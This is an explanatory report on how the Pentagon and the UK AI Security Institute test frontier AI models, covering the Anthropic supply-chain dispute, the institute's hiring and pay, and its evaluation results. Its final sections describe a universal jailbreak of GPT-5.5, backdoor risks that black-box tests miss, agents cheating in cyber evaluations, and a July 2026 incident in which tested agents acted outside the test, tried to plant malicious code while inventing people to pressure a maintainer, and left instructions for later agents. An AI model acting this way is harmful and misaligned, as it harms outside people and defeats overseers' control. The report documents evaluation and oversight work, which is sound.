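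The testing office has shrunk since it wrote the manual. In May 2025, less than two months before the awards to the four developers, Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its former size: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The department still has nearly 10,000 other test staff, but many work for the organisations that are buying the equipment, whereas the office's job was to check the results independently. Few of the other staff were AI specialists. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had no force-wide group of AI experts and was testing AI with improvised methods. The credential on testing AI is a small start on that problem.

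Congress set a more ambitious requirement in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Pentagon had to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The team must assess major AI systems by 2028 and will close by 2030. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it met the June deadline or who sits on the team. The officer also runs the office that signed the July agreements and has orders to deploy models within 30 days, so the framework will come from an office with a strong interest in approving models quickly.

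The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from some suppliers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver.

### The break with Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the two sides did not contest most of the facts in it. Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic in the order on 27 August.

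Until the dispute, Anthropic had been a supplier in good standing. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted it for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and since March 2025 the military had used Claude Gov, a less restricted version for national security users. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth's memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

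On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two separate laws.

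Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

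The Pentagon's case was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement, whatever the merits of the limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

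Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results. Judge Lin held that the law in her case covers sabotage by an adversary, and that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority did not dispute that Anthropic had acted in good faith, but held that this law does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malice, according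 to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Steptoe notes that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to refer to an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin had found that episode unpersuasive because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

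The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said in a television interview on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply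 Chain Risk*).

### What anyone can verify on a classified network

On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, did not repeat the claim, and the government's lawyers later said that access to a deployed model was not the department's real concern. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users type. Although the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for a year by then, it had based a national security decision partly on a claim about the product that it could not support in court.

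The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. This is technically possible, and black-box tests would probably miss a backdoor.

The Pentagon and cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing the answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic answers questions but does not supervise the testing. This account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in making the testing sound thorough, but government lawyers relied on it too. The lawyers also told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, as Huamani reported. Both can be true, because tests can show that a model does its job without ruling out hidden behaviour. The same difficulty applies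 to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unless the Pentagon has deeper access to the models that replaced Claude, it has no stronger assurance about them.

| Question about a model on a classified network | Who can answer it | Who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| What are people using it for? | The Pentagon, and any contractor that keeps the logs | The developer, if it has the access Anthropic had |
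| Has anyone altered it since approval? | Whoever holds the approved copy, by comparing files | The developer, which cannot reach the deployed copy |
| Was a new version trained to misbehave on a cue? | The developer knows most; nobody can rule it out by testing answers | The Pentagon, from prompts and answers alone |

Limits on how a model is used are as hard to check as the model itself. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon also rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These look similar to the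 limits the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic, though the exact wording may leave the military more room. If OpenAI cannot see classified prompts either, it has to trust the Pentagon to follow the limits.

### Integrators and developers' own staff

Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and analysis software, ran on Claude until the dispute. The Pentagon could put another model behind the same software, which made Claude easier to replace but leaves the department dependent on Palantir. The department's chief information officer had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days of 5 March, or by about 1 September. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Claude, with the Palantir work finished months earlier. The replacement overran despite its high priority, though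 the litigation may have slowed it.

Integrators also pass information between the military and the developer. The Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon, and Michael then cited the remark as evidence against the company.

When the problem is in the model, the developer's staff have to help fix it. An integrator can rewrite a model's instructions or send questions to a rival model, but it usually cannot retrain a closed one. At the CDC, Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic worked with the agency and its other contractors to make it usable for the agency's work. On classified systems, the developer's staff need security clearances to provide this help, and Anthropic's facility clearance allowed it to support such projects. The Pentagon has also commissioned some technology executives as reserve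 officers, who can advise it but are not there to inspect their own companies' models.

The Pentagon relied on Michael's office to assess whether Anthropic was dangerous, although its regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers because of its expertise, but he was also trying to close a deal with Anthropic. He dated the assessment 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The only other analysis was a preliminary report by an outside vendor, which Lin said provided no evidence of the alleged risks. A separate technical team with time to examine how Claude was deployed could have corrected the claim about shutting Claude off before the claim reached a judge.

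Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed agencies on Mythos, a model good at finding security flaws in software. Press reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

Michael has since said that the Pentagon's mistake was to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier. With several models it can compare answers and change supplier more easily. So far he has offered users' impressions as evidence, saying that people on Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster. Such comparisons help a buyer choose a product, but users are unlikely to notice a backdoor.

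The ban on Claude is also hard to enforce. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told Lin the designation under the law in her case would not stop a contractor from using Claude, on a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The restriction the appeals court upheld seems to reach further into contractors' work. To enforce it, the Pentagon would need to know which tools its contractors' programmers use, and finished code rarely shows which model helped write it.

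## How the UK AI Security Institute hires and keeps technical staff

Since 2023, the UK has had a separate technical team, the AI Security Institute, that tests frontier models before and after their release. It neither buys nor regulates the models, so its researchers have no contracts to negotiate with developers. By contrast, when the Pentagon had to judge whether Anthropic was a danger, it relied on the office that was negotiating with the company. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, with experience in companies, universities and non-profits. The government hired them outside the civil service's usual open competitions and paid them far more than it pays most officials. Keeping them looks harder. Both the chief technology officer and the chief scientist gave up those posts in 2026.

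### From 14 researchers to more than 100

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023 to build a research team inside government that could evaluate the most advanced models. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year, and recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express. The team started small, with 14 researchers according to a 2023 written parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament.

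In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave two reasons why the government wanted its own staff. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results, and tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would not regulate, certify models as safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release one, so a researcher who joined could influence developers but had no power to stop them.

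Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the AI Security Institute its current name in February 2025. He told Parliament that the name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025). In a reorganisation in July 2026, the government moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*).

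No exact public count of the AI Security Institute's staff exists. Its *About* page lists "100+" technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, while the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. The institute's figure is presumably more reliable, but "100+" could mean 101 or 150. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied with a list of international partnerships and gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

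The published funding figures cover different periods, so they can't be added together. The institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025. That would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it was probably a multi-year settlement that funds the annual budget, not an addition to it. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million five months before the 2026 Budget, so that figure can't include the Budget's new money, and it probably counts spending since 2023. Downing Street has since put the last Spending Review's contribution to a wider package of AI testing and cyber defence at £200 million, which is hard to reconcile with £240 million for the institute alone.

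In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Neither that report nor *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade body techUK, gives the period the money covers. If the government spread it over three years, the annual budget would grow by £40 million, or about 60%. If it spent everything in one year, the budget would nearly triple for that year, then fall back.

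### Hiring without an open competition

The British civil service must normally appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. This rule makes it hard for officials to give jobs to friends, but it slows hiring. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of government hiring, exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it or if it is part of a government employment scheme.

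The institute raised its recruitment problem with the Civil Service Commission in 2024. Its candidates were used to employers who took about a week from application to first day at work, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The science department argued that the institute had an urgent goal and needed skills other departments did not have.

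The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". Normally, a department must ask the Commission each time it wants to hire someone without a competition at Pay Band 2 (roughly director grade) or above. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees the conditions once, before the department has identified any candidates, and the department can then appoint people who meet them. The Commission also grants bulk approvals, which cover a group of people the department has already named.

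For a technical post at the institute, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The department makes a business case for a type of role. The Commission sets conditions on the role and on how the institute must assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews.
2. The candidate sends a CV and a short written statement.
3. The institute sets one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a coding test to do at home.
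4. The candidate has between two and four interviews, one of them with the institute's leadership.
5. The government checks the candidate's background and criminal record, and starts security vetting if the post needs it.
6. The department reports the appointment to the Commission, which checks that the institute met the conditions and publishes the names of most people appointed at Pay Band 2 and above.

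The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the middle steps, which apply to technical hiring generally. They resemble a technology company's process more than the usual civil service one. Even non-technical candidates don't have to answer in the fixed format of situation, task, action and result that many departments expect. The Commission gives no figure for how long the institute's hiring now takes, so it isn't clear how close it has come to a week.

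The Commission allowed only a small number of these appointments at first, then raised the limit after the institute improved its assessments and reporting. The Commission calls this "earned autonomy". Publishing the appointees' names is the main safeguard for people outside government. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments to the institute for the six months to September 2025. They include the heads of testing and of alignment (the study of whether models behave as intended), a chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers. The engineers appear on this list of director-level appointments because the Commission goes by salary as well as grade.

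The institute's 15 hires on the list were all appointed temporarily, for 24 months. The other 18 people, including academics at the Foreign Office and lawyers at the competition authority, were on secondment. The institute was the only body on the list that used class or bulk approvals to hire people outright.

The safeguards have gaps. The list leaves out anyone below Pay Band 2, so it doesn't show how many people the institute has hired this way. AI safety is a small field, and many candidates know their interviewers. The interviews can establish that the person hired is good, but without an open advertisement the institute can't tell whether someone better would have applied. A two-year limit reduces the damage from a poor choice, and given how few people can do this work, accepting these risks seems reasonable.

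The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it doesn't name, but by its own count exceptional hiring has not grown. Owen (2025), the Commission's chief executive, reports in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* that it considered 442 exceptions across government between January and November 2025, compared with 453 in the same months of 2024. Owen doesn't say whether the 2025 total includes each person hired under a class approval.

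Security vetting still limits hiring, and the Commission can't waive it. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor visas. But the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco for a 24-month post might therefore qualify for the lower levels only as the post ends. Not every role needs vetting, but the institute works with the intelligence agencies, and some of its most valuable findings will concern classified threats.

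Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, notes in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some experts can't share what they know in classified settings. He also thinks that practices meant to make hiring fair, such as hiding candidates' names and using standard interview panels, can make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills. In machine learning, a candidate's published papers and code are often the best evidence of ability, and assessors can't easily use them when the name is hidden.

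### Base salary and technical allowance

The institute's technical allowance is paid monthly with the standard civil service base salary, and lets the institute offer much more without changing the pay bands that apply to everyone else. The scale below comes from its *Expression of Interest* notice for researchers working on the control of AI agents.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
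|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total. The government has a separate pay scale for digital and data specialists, but the institute places these roles outside it because they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

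The government contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions, far more than most private employers, but nothing on the allowance. At level 7 that is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the allowance counted.

The institute's pay is very high by civil service standards. When it first advertised jobs in November 2023, at £85,000 to £135,000, the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack, a technology news site. In 2026 the institute sought an official to lead its work on pay at a salary of £44,620, at least £20,000 less than a newcomer at its level 3 earns.

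Developers pay much more. The institute's top rate of £145,000 is less than a fifth of average 2025 pay at OpenAI's London subsidiary excluding share awards, and about a sixteenth including them. Senior leaders at the institute can earn more, though the New York Times did not report how much.

The institute's budget could cover higher salaries. If it had 100 technical staff, all paid the level 7 rate, salaries and pension contributions would come to about £17 million a year, a quarter of its £66 million. Doubling those salaries would cost roughly another £15 million. The institute also has to pay for computing, research grants and other staff, but the new £120 million could cover the increase for several years. The top advertised rate has risen by only £10,000 since the first adverts. Pay is more likely held down by the difficulty of defending higher salaries to ministers, the public and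 other departments, whose own specialists would want the same.

Even if the institute doubled its salaries, its best-paid researchers would earn little more than a third of OpenAI's London average and would receive no shares. The government can't close that gap, so it has to judge what a partial increase would achieve. A higher salary might keep a researcher with a mortgage and young children, but it would do little to keep one who could get shares in a developer shortly before it goes public.

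### How long people stay, and where they go

The government does not appear to have published a turnover rate for the institute. If all 100 technical staff were on 24-month appointments and left at the end, the institute would have to replace about 50 people a year. The real rate is probably lower, because some staff hold longer posts and some presumably renew. To stay on, a temporary appointee would generally have to win an open competition or get the Commission to agree to an extension. The scheme began in 2024, so its first two-year appointments would have run out in 2026.

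Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, left in 2025 when he was promoted to interim head of AI at the government's science department. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, succeeded him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government named Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, as permanent director.

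Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, left that full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She also stepped down as the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she will continue to advise the institute as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement names no successor as chief technology officer.

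UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reported Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind in early 2024. He was still the institute's chief scientist in June 2026, but by November its careers page listed him as its former chief scientist, with no reason for his departure or mention of where he went. In October the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director on its job board. Chris Summerfield, previously at Oxford and Google DeepMind, had held that post in June. It may have been vacant by October, or the institute may only have been planning for a vacancy.

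Three of the four executives the institute listed in June had left those posts by November, and it was looking for candidates for the fourth post. None of them is known to have gone to a frontier developer. Some experienced staff have stayed. Nate Burnikell was head of safety at the 2023 taskforce, then deputy director of the institute's research unit and then chief strategy officer, according to a government biography. In November, Burnikell and de Zoete signed the institute's letter to the prime minister about growing AI risks. Both have known the institute since its beginnings, but unlike Leung and Irving, neither seems to have worked at a frontier developer.

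Less is public about researchers below that level. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, where he runs programmes for AI safety researchers. People who make such moves still add to the supply of specialists the AI Security Institute can recruit. While he worked at the AI Security Institute, he and a colleague developed training that reached more than 400 civil servants, so some of his knowledge stayed in government.

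A move to a developer would be more awkward, because the leaver would know how the institute tests that company's models. In October 2025 the Commission took over advising on the jobs that senior officials take after leaving, and it considered 20 cases in its first seven weeks. These involved some of the most senior former officials, so departments probably decide most cases involving people who leave the institute.

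The public argument so far has been about Matt Clifford, who was the prime minister's AI adviser before Leung and did not work for the institute. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the minister what assessment the government had made before allowing it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, already held a stake in Anthropic when he joined, and sold it afterwards. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

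### What attracts researchers and what might push them out

The institute offers researchers access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom from commercial deadlines, chances to publish, and direct access to Downing Street. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty".

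Most of this evidence comes from the institute's recruiting pages and from people who work there, and some of the attractions are weaker than they sound. The institute advertises "privileged access" to how developers build their models, while the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be true if the access covers safety decisions but not training. Testing an unreleased model is a rare opportunity for an academic, but a researcher from a developer has already had more access and can regain it by returning. Freedom to publish is also limited, since the institute shares much of its work only with particular agencies and companies.

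Besides vetting, Wallich was frustrated by rigid promotion structures, and he thinks governments often overlook pay and internal management. This is one person's account, but he has left and has less reason than the recruiters to soften his criticism.

Management evidently shared the concern about pay. In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for someone to work on pay, reward and retention, and *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* describes these as top priorities for the director and chief technology officer. The duties include retention projects, "complex pay proposals" for senior staff, and new forms of reward outside the standard ones. The advert doesn't give the number of leavers, so the scale of the problem is unclear, but the institute would be unlikely to dedicate an official to pay and retention if it kept staff easily.

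Pay probably matters more for keeping people than for attracting them. Everyone who joins has already accepted a lower salary, but they give up more each year that developers' shares rise, while the institute's top rate hardly moves. Someone who turned down Anthropic shares in 2023 would have known by 2026 roughly how much money they had given up. On a two-year appointment, that person has to reconsider at a fixed date, when a developer may have an offer ready and the institute may have only another temporary post available.

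Short stays have some advantages. New staff bring recent knowledge of how developers work, which goes out of date quickly, and researchers are more likely to accept a low salary for two years than for ten. The institute loses more when the person leaving built a test that nobody else fully understands, or was the one a developer's safety team trusted. It publishes some of its testing software, which helps preserve part of that knowledge.

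The government is giving the institute more work. On 30 November 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 summit, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was offering its expertise to other countries and AI companies. The extra £120 million could pay for more staff to do this, but the same Budget set aside £100 million for an AI biosecurity lab, which will need some of the same specialists.

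## What the UK institute's tests have found

The UK institute's published results are the most direct evidence on whether a public team can match the developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had evaluated more than 30 leading models by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had shared most of its results only within government and with AI companies. It published much more in 2026, and developers also include some of its findings in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. The institute's staff have broken a developer's safeguards in a few hours, and have found dangerous behaviour that the developer's own published tests did not reveal. It is more doubtful whether they can measure the most a new model can do, because developers now test their models on harder targets.

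### How the institute gets models

The institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. It gets access under voluntary agreements with the major companies (Country News, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). It has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, in May 2026, Microsoft.

The institute gets better access to models than customers do. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it gave the institute a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer cyber requests. The second version matters because a model that refuses to attack a test network scores zero, so the evaluator learns nothing about its ability. Developers also let the institute switch off their cyber classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Under Charnock and colleagues' classification, this is still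 black-box access, though a good form of it.

Developers withhold training details from the institute, and it sometimes also lacks material that seems easy to provide. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute had planned to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests. It also ran short of time, as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute could not finish testing how well an overseer could monitor Astra when the model works as an agent, which is how many customers use it.

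AISI can test models with downloadable weights without an agreement with the developer. In July 2026 it reported that two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This makes early access to closed models more useful to the government. If officials learn in April that a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, they can expect anyone to be able to download a model with a similar ability between August and November.

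### Testing Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too powerful for general release. The institute ran two sets of tests on the model and described them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. It tried each of the harder tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts.

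Real attackers have to combine many such skills, so the institute also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

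The table shows results on this range with 95% confidence intervals for the success rates, calculated with the exact binomial method. The May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and the GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI's system card for that model.

| Model | Complete takeovers | Success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
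| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models with similar scores. If GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as one success against three would appear by chance more than half the time. A gap as large as none against six would appear only about 1% of the time, so the improvement from Opus 4.6 to the newer Mythos Preview is probably real. Long attempts are expensive, which presumably explains why each model had only ten. The models were still improving as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money or time might do better.

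The same caution applies to the shorter tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five tries, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. Those percentages are consistent with GPT-5.5 solving 19 of 21 tasks and GPT-5.4 solving 15, and the margins of error overlap.

The institute's results agreed with Anthropic's judgement that the model was unusually dangerous. The institute mainly added a common measure for comparing models, because it can run the same tests on unreleased models from rival developers, which the developers can't do themselves. Its test of GPT-5.5 showed the government within weeks that a second company's model could take over the same network.

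The range was an easy target in some respects, because it had no defenders or defensive software and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It also could not say much about industrial equipment, because in April the model got stuck in the office computers of a second range, "Cooling Tower", before it reached the industrial part. A month later, the newer version completed that range in three of ten attempts.

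The institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. By then, OpenAI was moving to real targets. In its tests of Astra, published in September, up to 64 copies of the model worked together to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and experts were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. OpenAI seems to have been ahead of the institute in measuring how far a model can go against a serious defence, at least in published work.

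### Six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards

The institute also tries to bypass models' safeguards. It found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single method that works on many forbidden requests. The jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model was working as an agent over many turns. Expert testers took six hours to develop it.

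OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute tried to check them, but the version it received had a configuration problem, so it could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model without that confirmation. It reported that the launch version blocked every verified severe cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, but those were different attacks.

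This is the clearest case of the institute finding something a developer had missed, or at least had not fixed. The task suits a small team because an attacker needs only one way in, while the developer has to close all of them. Every system the institute had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, although protection was improving and varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

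Developers are putting far more resources into the same work. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, the equivalent of running one chip for nearly 23 years. Much of its testing also drew on the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says makes weaknesses easier to find. Six hours may therefore not be enough next time. The comparison would be fairer if the institute always had the same information, which would cost a developer much less to provide than the computing did.

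### The accident in July

On 28 July 2026 the institute discovered that some of the models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The institute had given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

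In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

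By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do so again. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and the 3/n rule and similar calculations are valid only for independent runs.

The institute's own mistakes contributed. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within the rules, although agents also went out of bounds in runs without that fault. The behaviour began on 25 July. No system was monitoring the test as it ran, so the security team noticed only three days later, when data was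 leaving through an anonymity network. The team then contained the problem within an hour.

A week earlier the institute had announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so it knew that models were looking for routes its testers had not intended. Developers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI tightened the controls on its own training and testing after a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Running these tests safely now takes its own skills, which neither the institute nor the developers had mastered by that summer.

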